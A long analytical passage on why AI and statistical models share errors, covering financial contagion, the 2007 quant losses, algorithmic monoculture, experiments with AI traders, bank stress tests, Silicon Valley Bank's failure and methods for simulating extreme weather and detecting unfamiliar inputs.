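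Differences in meaning between models' answers did not predict fewer shared errors. Controlling only for accuracy, the correlation between the two was −0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Tieman and Markou also controlled for the compression measure, it rose to +0.160. The meaning and compression measures overlap heavily, so the second figure reflects only the small part of the meaning measure that remains after removing the overlap. It does not show that differences in meaning cause shared errors. The results do suggest that a user can't judge whether two models will fail separately by checking whether their answers express different ideas.

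A correlation of −0.216 is modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in rankings that the other factors leave unexplained. It also depends on the shuffling step, without which models that were further apart shared slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou give a good reason for this correction, but a test on new models would make the result more convincing. They did not test whether choosing models by this measure makes a group more reliable.

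### From quiz questions to crises

Most of these results concern older models. The newest in the HELM and Hugging Face data date from 2024, and Jo and colleagues reanalysed much the same data. Spiro's three models are from the same period. Only Tieman and Markou tested models from 2026, including versions of GPT-5.6, alongside older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. Their results suggest that recent models still share errors more often than chance would predict. Nobody has repeated the comparison by accuracy on the latest models, so it is unknown whether errors have kept growing more alike as models have improved since 2024.

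The difference between quiz questions and crises matters more than the age of the models. The answer to a quiz question usually appears in the training text or follows from it, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to learn or apply it. If a crisis has a new cause, the text may contain no answer to learn. The agreement rates of 60% and 42% are averages over thousands of quiz questions, and they could be far too high or far too low for crises with new causes.

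Whether language models make the same error probably depends on what their training text says. If it gives no hint either way, the models may guess differently, and a user could take their disagreement as a warning. If it contains a confident consensus that turns out to be wrong, they will probably all repeat it. For example, the financial commentary available to train a model before 2008 stated many times that American house prices do not fall nationwide. Shared errors have already appeared in weather forecasting, where AI models trained on the same history erred in the same direction on record heat and cold.

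The studies also mostly compare models in pairs, and pairwise figures aren't enough to work out how often a whole group fails together. The leaderboards already store every model's answer to every question, so researchers could count the questions that all the models in a group got wrong.

For crises, researchers could use forecasting questions on which informed people were confident and mistaken. Suppose a crowd of forecasters gives 1,000 different events a 5% chance each, and 80 of them happen instead of the expected 50. Researchers could ask several models the same questions before the outcomes are known. If the models also average about 5%, they share the crowd's overconfidence, and if some average closer to 8%, they add something the crowd lacks. Researchers would need to judge the models on all 1,000 events, because a model that gave every event a high probability would do best on the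 80 that happened.

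## When many users act on the same mistake

A shared error is a mistake that several financial models make at once. A shared action is something their users do at once, such as selling the same bonds. When users act on a shared error in this way, they can enlarge the original loss, which is called amplification.

Shared errors and shared actions can occur separately. Two banks with the same faulty forecast may respond differently if one has plenty of capital and the other has to sell assets. Depositors who all withdraw their money from an insolvent bank are acting alike, but not because of a shared error.

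### A forced-selling loop

Suppose twenty funds each have $20 million of their own capital. Their risk models were trained on data from calm years and underestimate how far a certain type of bond can fall. Relying on these models, lenders let each fund hold bonds worth five times its capital, so each borrows $80 million and holds $100 million of the same bonds. Suppose also that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%.

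Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. Each fund loses $2 million and has $18 million of capital left, which supports only $90 million of bonds. Its bonds are worth $98 million, so it must sell $8 million. All twenty funds together sell $160 million, and the price falls by another 1.6%, which causes new losses and more sales:

| Round | Price fall | Loss per fund | Sales per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
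| Bad news | 2.0% | $2.0 million | $8.0 million |
| After the first sales | 1.6% | $1.4 million | $5.8 million |
| After the second sales | 1.2% | $1.0 million | $3.8 million |
| After the third sales | 0.8% | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |

By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 6.5% and each fund has lost 29% of its capital, compared with the 10% it would have lost from the bad news alone.

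The shared error matters because it let the funds borrow too much. If better models had limited them to twice their capital, the same news would have lowered the price by only 2.2% in total. Their similar positions also matter. If only five of the funds had held these bonds, with the same faulty model and borrowing, the total fall would have been 2.5%.

### The quant funds in August 2007

Some hedge funds seem to have gone through a loop like this in August 2007. They used statistical models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to bet against ("short"), in equal amounts, so that the effects of market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. On 7 and 8 August, several of the most successful funds lost heavily while the US stock market rose. The press reported that they had lost between 5% and 30% since the start of the month.

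The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and shorted those that had done best. They calculated its returns without leverage and with leverage of 8:1, which they thought realistic for funds at the time:

| Date | Strategy, unleveraged | Strategy, 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 index |
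|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of only 0.52%. With leverage, it lost a quarter of its value in three days and then recovered most of the loss on the fourth. A fund that kept its positions throughout would have lost about 7% over the four days, while one that halved them before the rebound would have lost about 16%.

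Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund, or a bank's trading desk, suddenly sold a portfolio of this type, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and those funds then cut their own positions. The rebound supports this account, because a price change caused by forced selling should reverse when the selling stops, while one caused by bad news about companies should last.

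Many of the funds looked for the same patterns in prices and company accounts, and some built their portfolios with the same commercial software. Competition had reduced their profits. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. By 2007 it needed leverage of about 9:1 to earn what it had earned with 2:1 in 1998, so funds that wanted to keep their old returns had to borrow much more.

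The rebound also suggests that the models' stock picks were not badly wrong. The funds' shared mistake was to misjudge how many of them held the same positions and how quickly they would all sell. A bank analyst quoted in Khandani and Lo (2008) wrote that risk models had not allowed for quantitative funds "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

They would not have learned of the danger from past crises. When Russia defaulted in August 1998 and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, the simulated strategy was hardly affected. A fund that tested its model on that crisis would have concluded that turmoil in the bond market would not hurt the strategy. But in 1998 fewer funds followed such strategies, and they probably borrowed less.

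For their second paper, Khandani and Lo examined trades at five-minute intervals and found signs that funds had begun to unwind such portfolios in July, then sold in a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, also seem to have withdrawn money, which would have made each sale move prices further.

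Nobody has publicly identified the first seller, and both papers rely on simulated portfolios. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and advise readers to be sceptical. The size and timing of the simulated losses are calculated from real prices, but the chain of forced sales is inferred from those losses.

### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even without forced selling. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own evaluator or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

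Here is a simplified version. One candidate is worth 10 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. A firm's own evaluator picks out the best candidate 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The algorithm does so 70% of the time, but when it misses the best candidate, it ranks that person so low that neither firm using it will make the hire. Each firm can then expect, on average:

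| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.25 | 3.50 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and expect 3.50 each, less than the 3.75 each would have expected if both had kept their own evaluators. This loss can occur without a crisis or unusual event, because two independent evaluators both miss the best candidate only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), while the shared algorithm misses 30% of the time.

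In this example, the loss disappears if the algorithm is more than 75% accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under one standard model of ranking errors, however good the human evaluators are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it lowers their combined result. Under another standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses they calculated were often small. In one case with three candidates the loss was about 4%, and in a case with three firms, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

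Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and algorithms, firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half the best possible total. But they assume that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption for the cases it affects, as when the banks' models rated foreign-currency loans as safer than other loans. They also show that the guarantee weakens as such biases grow, and that the loss has no limit unless the bias is limited.

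Applicants can, on average, get jobs they like better when firms share a scoring algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which applicants choose among the firms that make them an offer. When all firms use the same score, anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes the job they like best. When firms score applicants independently, a successful applicant may get only one offer, often from a firm they ranked low.

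Firms and some strong applicants do worse under a shared score, because it makes the same mistakes everywhere. An applicant with an 80% chance of meeting the cutoff on a shared score has a 20% chance of being rejected by every firm. If 25 firms used independent scores, competition would raise the cutoff, but even if this applicant's chance at each firm fell to 30%, the chance of rejection by all 25 would be about 1 in 7,500.

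In this model, sharing a score does not increase the number of people whom every firm rejects, because firms always fill a fixed number of jobs. Lending may work differently because banks can lend less. If every bank uses a model that wrongly rates a group of borrowers as risky, no bank has to lend to them, and the total number of loans can fall.

### Do AI traders follow one another?

Many people worry that AI will make investors herd, and that herding will make markets less stable. Liu, an economist who discussed the first study below at a conference, pointed out that AI could instead reduce herding, or that herding could make markets more stable.

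Economists usually define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to copy other people. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals. Participants traded an asset of unknown value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see how earlier participants had traded. Across versions of the experiment, the models followed their own clues in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their clues because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the trend.

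Copying less was not always wise, because earlier trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often, though still not readily. When the labels were changed so that red stood for a high value and green for a low one, the models made very few rational decisions, probably because they had learned the colours' usual meanings from human text.

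This is good evidence that language models do not have a strong tendency to copy other traders. But we can learn little from it about whether they would all trade the same way in a real market, because the experiment gave each trader a separate clue. If a thousand models read the same news and each acts on its own reading, they may all sell without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the effects of many investors using the same model.

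In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Everyone should withdraw if the fund's investments are bad enough and stay if they are good enough. In between, each investor's best choice is to do what the others do.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates how well each choice pays and updates the estimate after every result. When the fund had some risk of default, these investors all withdrew, even when the investments were strong and staying would have been better.

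The way they learn explains this. Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 2 with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. The algorithm starts with the correct estimate of 1.6 for staying and moves it halfway towards each new result. A single default lowers the estimate to 0.8, below the 1 it gets from withdrawing, so it starts to withdraw. It then rarely gets the good results from staying that would correct its estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that burned itself once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one.

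Language models did not have this problem, because they reasoned about the average payoff instead of learning from a run of results. They never withdrew when the investments were strong. Summarizing the work in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) explain that some models withdrew in the middle range and others stayed. The models were identical copies with identical instructions, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate information about the investments, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to act together.

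The experiment shows that using the same model doesn't guarantee the same action, and that separate learners can all make the same mistake without copying one another if their method overreacts to the same kind of experience. Q-learning in a stylised game is much simpler than a real trading system, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### When AI traders read the same false news

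In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was correlated across models. Averaging even many such models would still leave about half of one model's variance, roughly the same as averaging two independent models.

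The correlation was higher for more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence for the trend than 21 independent observations would be.

They then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose, because the models bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

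This reversed when every AI trader received eight comments in each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value rises to $120 while the price is still $100. A trader should buy, but one who believes the comments will estimate the value at about $92 to $96 and sell. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. All their trades had moved the price in the right direction with neutral comments, but only 42% to 68% did with the misleading ones, depending on the model.

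The test was severe because the comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower value. Each market also contained only one type of language model, so the results don't show whether a mixture would have done better. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), another simulation, found that AI traders disagreed with one another and traded more when they disagreed more, as people do. It also reports behaviour familiar from studies of human investors, which makes it harder to treat AI traders as simply more rational than people.

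The experiments do not support a general claim that AI causes herding. Language models copied others less than professionals did, and sharing accurate information improved prices. The danger is greater when the information is wrong or when a learning method overreacts to losses. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether AI traders herd more when markets are under stress. The experiments discussed here also left out the borrowing limits that drove the forced-selling loop. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, calls simultaneous selling by similar systems "mechanistically plausible", which fairly describes the evidence so far.

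### What financial authorities say and what they can measure

Officials have mostly described herding as a possibility. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, which could amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, raised a similar concern in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, summarises a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board that also stresses AI's potential benefits,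 including better risk management.

The economist Jon Danielsson has argued for some years that AI could make crises worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) list malicious use, misinformation and misalignment among the ways it could undermine stability. In later work, which Anand and colleagues summarise, Danielsson and Uthemann model investors whose AI systems process information well, react quickly and rely on common data. These features can make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

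Speed could make the fall in the forced-selling example much worse. If the twenty funds sell before buyers have time to respond, each $100 million of sales might lower the price by 2% instead of 1%. The same bad news would then lower the price by about 24% in total, instead of 6.5%. But fast systems could also limit the fall if some belong to buyers who recognise a bargain and have money to spend.

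*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier's (2026) paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, describes what he calls asymmetric understanding. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. A central bank might then not know in advance whether many agents would respond to an announcement in the same way. Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks. The Q-learning investors are a small example of behaviour that would surprise a regulator who looked only at the fund's investments, though researchers could explain it afterwards.

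Authorities have little data on how similar firms' AI systems are. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage and that authorities lacked comparable data. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of US share trading by volume, but that figure doesn't measure how similar the systems are.

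A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. The three suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data.

These percentages count the suppliers that firms named, so a bank that uses a model to summarise emails may count as much as one that uses it to trade. Even a better count of suppliers would not be enough to measure the danger. The seven models in the study by Ross and colleagues made correlated trades even when they came from different companies, while identical copies of one model made different decisions about whether to withdraw from a fund. To estimate the risk of forced selling, a regulator would also need to know which assets the firms hold, how much they have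 borrowed and what would force them to sell.

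## Finding what the record leaves out

A bank can look for gaps in its own model before a crisis exposes them, even though it cannot control how other lenders behave. Every method for filling those gaps uses information from outside the record and can fail when that information is wrong.

### Auditing a model's inputs

The cheapest check is to see how far each input has moved. An analyst lists the lowest and highest value of every variable in the record, then writes down the range that seems possible from theory or from other countries' experience. The analyst then changes one input at a time and watches the forecast. For the twenty banks, part of the result might look like this, for a foreign-currency loan with a 2.9% chance of default today:

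| Input | Range in the record | Possible range | Forecast at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 3–11% | 3–25% | 7.0% |
| Fall in the home currency | 0% | 0–50% | 2.9% |
| Home interest rate minus the neighbour's | always 2 points | −1 to 15 points | 6.8% |

The forecast doesn't respond to the currency at all, but this only reflects how the software treats a column that never changes. A flat response would suggest that the currency has little effect on defaults only if the currency had often moved. The 6.8% in the last row is no better founded, because it depends on an arbitrary split. The two interest rates always moved together, so the software divided their effect equally between them.

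Changing one input at a time misses the effects of several changing together. A broken peg, for example, would probably come with higher interest rates and unemployment. There are many combinations to test, since twenty inputs make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The audit also covers only variables that have a column in the data. To find something like the unchanged bankruptcy law, the analyst has to check which of the laws, contracts and policies that lending depends on have never changed.

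Banks already change one input by hand, the interest rate. They raise or lower it by a point or two in a cash-flow model and recalculate the value of everything they own and owe. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of capital. If the bonds have a duration of six years (roughly, the average time until they pay out), a two-point rise in rates cuts their value by about 12%, or $12 billion. Deposits that pay little interest save the bank more when rates are high, and the saving lasts as long as customers leave their money in the bank. If the deposits have a duration of one year, the saving is worth $1.8 billion, and the net loss of $10.2 billion is more than the bank's capital. If the bank assumes four years instead, the saving is $7.2 billion and the loss is $4.8 billion.

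Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) changed the same assumption before it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the results of calculations like these breached the bank's own risk limits for years. In April 2022, SVB responded by lengthening the assumed duration of its deposits, which made the risk look smaller but did not reduce it. SVB had little evidence for the change. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were exceptionally low, and many of its deposits had therefore never been through a large rise in rates.

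SVB also began removing its hedges against rising rates in March 2022. That November, the Federal Reserve (2022) told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable", because they showed income growing as rates rose while managers were forecasting that income would fall. The bank failed less than four months later. The calculation had shown the danger years earlier, but managers could change its assumptions more easily than they could reduce the bank's risk.

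### Supplying the effect from theory

A structural model sets out the causes of an outcome, so it can include an effect that the record lacks. Suppose the banks' foreign-currency borrowers spend 25% of their income on repayments. If the home currency loses 30% of its value, that share rises to 36%. A survey of household budgets, which can be done without a crisis, might show that 20% of these borrowers could not pay that much and still cover food, heating and taxes. The bank can then forecast a default rate of about 20% instead of 2.9%.

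The bank could also look up borrowers in its record who already spent 36% of their income on repayments. Suppose 6% of them defaulted. That figure is probably too low for borrowers whose repayments jump overnight, because the borrowers in the record chose large loans and a lender judged that they could afford them. No lender has checked whether borrowers hit by a sudden jump can afford the higher repayments.

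The 20% could be wrong too. If half the households that cannot pay get help from relatives or sell a car, the rate is 10%. If the crisis also costs many people their jobs, it could be 30%. A theory can even lead a bank to predict the wrong direction. A cheaper currency helps exporters sell abroad and hire more workers, so a bank that included only this effect would predict fewer defaults after the peg broke, and its forecast would be worse than if it had ignored the exchange rate.

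Parts of a structural model can be tested against the record. If higher interest rates once raised repayments from 25% to 30% of income, the model should reproduce the defaults that followed. But it could pass this test and still be wrong about defaults at 36%, or about what else happens in a currency crisis.

Weather forecasters have a stronger theory, because the laws of physics also hold for storms nobody has seen. Some newer weather models combine physics with machine learning. NeuralGCM, for example, calculates large-scale winds and temperatures from physical equations and uses a neural network trained on past weather to estimate the effects those equations leave out.

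Correct equations can still give wrong answers if the calculation is too coarse. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM with a grid of about 300 km to simulate Hurricane Fiona, which crossed the western Atlantic in September 2022. The real storm's central pressure stayed at about 930–935 hectopascals for two days. The simulated pressure never fell below 976 hectopascals because the grid was too coarse to represent the centre of a hurricane.

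### Simulating extremes

A realistic simulation can provide examples of events missing from the record, but waiting for them to happen by chance is slow, because a once-in-1,000-years storm appears about once in every 1,000 simulated years.

Hakim and Agrawal steered the simulation towards an extreme instead. They left the model's parameters alone and used gradient descent to adjust the weather at the start of the forecast, so as to minimise

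loss = (forecast − target)² + penalty for large changes + penalty for sudden jumps in the first hour

The target was very low pressure off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States two days later. After 1,000 rounds of small adjustments, the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, whereas the real Fiona travelled north to Nova Scotia. The simulated storm's pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940. Two finer-grid versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered weather, gave 927 and 929. The method also turned four other hurricanes into storms with lower pressure than Sandy.

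The storm's strength depends partly on how heavily the researchers choose to penalize large changes. With a penalty five times as strong, the pressure fell only to about 940, and with no penalty it fell to 896. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is, so an emergency planner could use it as a scenario, but an insurer could not use it to set a price. When Hakim and Agrawal altered the starting temperatures at random 1,000 times, none of the resulting storms came close to the steered one. The steered storm also needed a mass of cold air about as cold as any that nearby weather balloons had recorded at that time of year, so it may be near the limit of what is possible. Most of its extra strength came from changes to the surrounding weather rather than to the hurricane itself, but this could be a side effect of the coarse grid.

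In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a method that does estimate probabilities. They studied heatwaves in France and the US Midwest by running 400 simulations in PlaSim, a simplified climate model, from 2 July to early August. At regular intervals, a fast neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output forecast how hot each simulation would become. The algorithm copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stopped those with the coolest.

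To keep the probabilities correct, each copy counts for less. A simulation that comes from six doublings in a row counts as 1/64 of an ordinary one. If one such simulation out of 400 ends in a severe heatwave, the estimated chance is 1/(64 × 400), or once in 25,600 summers.

Lancelin and colleagues checked their estimates against 50,000 ordinary simulations. With 400 guided simulations, they correctly estimated the strength of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 unguided simulations were accurate only for heatwaves up to about as rare as one in 50 years. For a one-in-10,000-year heatwave, the method was generally more than 100 times as efficient, although by one measure the gain for France was much smaller. The correct answers also fell within the range given by extreme value theory, but that range was up to four times as wide.

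The neural network could not have done this alone, because when Lancelin and colleagues used it to generate heatwaves directly, it was inaccurate even for those that occur every decade or so. As a guide, it only had to pick out the simulations likely to become hottest, while PlaSim produced the weather. An AI model can therefore help find extremes that it cannot reliably predict itself. But the estimates describe heatwaves in PlaSim with an unchanging climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely these match real heatwaves.

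Where no good simulation exists, a modeller can instead assume how often extremes occur. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, added a term to the usual training error:

loss = average error on the data + λ × (distance between the model's range of outputs and an assumed range)

The distance is small when the model produces extreme values about as often as the modeller assumes they occur, and λ sets how heavily the distance counts in training. Chang and Sapsis tested the method on US rainfall. They trained networks to turn coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones, using only half a year of examples that contained no extremes. An ordinary network missed the heaviest rain in a 25-year period. A network trained with the extra term produced very heavy rain about as often as it really fell, but its typical error across all the maps was 8% larger. It sometimes put the heavy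 rain in the wrong place, or on a day when no rain that heavy fell.

In most of their tests, Chang and Sapsis supplied the true frequency of extremes, which a forecaster facing an unprecedented event would not know. When they assumed heavier extremes than the real ones, the network produced heavier rain, but they warn that this isn't evidence that such rain will fall. A forecaster also can't learn what causes extremes from how often they occur. In a simpler test, they trained twenty networks to fill in a peak that was missing from the data, and the networks put it in very different places.

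If one of the twenty banks assumed that 2% of years have default rates above 10%, this method could make its model predict such years. But the exchange rate never varied in the training data, so the model would have to link the bad years to an input that did vary, such as unemployment. The bank might then hold more capital, which would help, but it would still rate foreign-currency loans as the safest.

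### Leaving out a whole class of crisis

Testing on randomly chosen data cannot show whether any of these additions work, because that data resembles the training data. A harder test is to remove every example of one class of crisis, train the model on the rest, and test it on the missing class. The experiment that removed strong tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data was a test of this kind.

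Suppose researchers sort 60 banking crises into property crashes, currency crises, government defaults and bank runs. A model tested on a random sample of these crises might catch 80% of them. If the researchers leave all the property crashes out of the training data, the model might still catch 65% of them, because credit booms come before other crises too. If they leave out all the currency crises instead, it might catch only 20% of those. A country with a long-standing currency peg would then have reason not to rely on the 80% figure.

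The researchers have to remove the class completely, including the warning years before each crisis, and choose all the model's settings before they look at the results. Partial removal can make a model look better than it is, as it did in the shuffled tests of early-warning models.

The main weakness is that there are few classes. If a model does well on all four, its true chance of doing well on a new class could still be as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%. Even that calculation holds only if the next crisis is a random draw from the same kinds of crisis, and a new mechanism may resemble none of them. Many crises also fit several classes. In Iceland in 2008, the banks collapsed and the currency fell sharply, so the result would depend on which class the researchers chose for that case.

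The test may be most useful for comparing remedies. Researchers could train models only on countries and years with a fixed exchange rate, then test them on countries whose currency fell. The algebra already shows that a purely statistical model would learn nothing about the fall from this data, but a structural model might do better. If 12% of foreign-currency loans defaulted in those countries, the structural forecast of 20% would be wrong by 8 percentage points and the statistical forecast of 2.9% by about 9. The theory would have improved the forecast only slightly, though the structural forecast would be too high, which is the more cautious error.

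### The stress test that left out rising interest rates

A stress test calculates losses in an assumed scenario, so nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is. But people still have to choose the scenario, and they often choose one that resembles the last crisis.

The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) describes a severe recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by more than a quarter. Inflation drops from 8¼% to about 1¼% within a year. Short-term interest rates stay near zero throughout, and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls to ¾%. The Federal Reserve actually raised short-term rates above 4.5% by February 2023 to bring inflation down. Even in the test's baseline scenario, which was based on economists' forecasts, short-term rates reached only about 1½% by early 2025.

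For some banks, whether interest rates rise or fall matters more than how severe the recession is. In the official scenario, the ten-year yield falls by about ¾ of a point, so bonds with a duration of six years gain about 4.5% in value. In reality, the yield had risen by about 2½ points by early March 2023, which would cut the value of the same bonds by about 15%. A bank with many long-term bonds would therefore have looked stronger in the scenario than in normal times.

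SVB never took this test. According to Fortune (2023), the bank only reached the $100 billion size threshold at the end of 2021, and new entrants had two to three years to prepare. The scenario's omission of rising rates therefore didn't cause SVB's failure, but the main test would not have exposed the bank's weakness even if SVB had taken it. A separate part of the 2022 test did include rising bond yields, but it applied to the trading positions of the banks with the largest trading businesses. SVB's board had a similar gap in its formal risk limits, where the only interest-rate measure was the effect on income of a gradual one-point fall in rates.

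Scenarios from other years had the same omission as those from 2022. CU Times (2023) found that, apart from 2013 and 2015, the Federal Reserve's scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling inflation and falling short-term rates. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, explains that the Federal Reserve's own policy required unemployment to rise to at least 10% and house prices to fall steeply, conditions that came with falling rates in past recessions. The scenarios therefore had the same flaw as a model trained on variables that always moved together.

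Adding the missing variable may not be enough. Barr described an extra test with higher inflation, in which banks' trading losses were smaller than in the main test. But the extra test did not cover the unrealised losses that rising rates cause on bonds, which were SVB's problem. Barr proposed several exploratory scenarios that would not affect banks' capital requirements, and thought a fairly small number could cover most risks. Barr also thought that if the test were the same every year, banks might all move into the assets it is lenient on.

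The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) again describes a severe recession with falling interest rates in the scenario that helps set capital requirements. Rates fell less than in the previous year's scenario, so banks were still projected to gain on bonds, but by less (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve now uses a small economic model to calculate inflation and part of the path of interest rates from the assumed rise in unemployment. This keeps the scenario consistent, but it probably also makes unusual combinations, such as a banking crisis with high inflation, less likely to appear.

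### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works back to what could cause it. Suppose one of the twenty banks has capital equal to 8% of its loans and loses half the value of each loan that defaults. It fails if 16% of its loans default. If 40% of its loans are in foreign currency and 4% of the others default, the bank fails when 34% of the foreign-currency loans default (0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 4% = 16%).

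The bank's managers must now ask what could make a third of these borrowers default at once, and a fall in the currency is an obvious candidate. They reached this scenario by simple accounting, without using the default model that had rated those loans as safe. A reverse stress test can therefore reveal a risk that an ordinary forecast would also miss.

The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a large exercise of this kind in 2026, the *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. Each of the 110 banks covered had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by three percentage points. In an ordinary test all banks face the same scenario, but the ECB says it wanted to see how well banks could analyse threats to their own business.

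The results show how people can weaken the method. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. A bank asked to invent a shock may well choose one already in the news, so the exercise reveals little new. Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026) describes two other weaknesses. Some banks relied on unrealistic plans for limiting the damage, and some showed large capital losses with hardly any effect on their access to cash.

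SVB's failure shows why the last assumption is dangerous. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital, and depositors ran the next day. A three-point loss of capital is also some way short of failure, so a bank whose ratio fell from 15% to 12% would have completed the exercise without considering what would make it fail.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to predict

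A bank can also add a detector that measures how much a new case differs from the training data. If the difference is above a threshold, the model makes no prediction and the case goes to a person. But a detector built from the same record as the model can easily miss a broken currency peg.

Suppose the detector standardises 50 inputs, squares each one's distance from its average, and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve, the total for an ordinary case is about 50, give or take 10. Common software divides a constant column by 1, so an exchange rate that stayed at 2 throughout the training data and then moves to 3 adds only 1 to the total, far too little to set off an alarm. If the software has already deleted the column, the move adds nothing.

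Many detectors use a neural network's internal layers instead of its raw inputs. This often works better for images, where individual pixel values mean little. But a network trained to predict defaults keeps the information that helped it do so in the record, and the exchange rate never helped. If training has shrunk the exchange rate's weight almost to zero, the internal layers produce nearly the same values before and after the peg breaks, so the detector treats the new cases as familiar.

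*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) says the field's central difficulty is that the internal representations networks learn often do not work well for kinds of anomaly the networks have never encountered. At the time, detectors for large images could not even reliably recognise random noise as unusual. Recent models still give little warning of some extremes, such as the many station heat records that AI weather ensembles missed in 2022.

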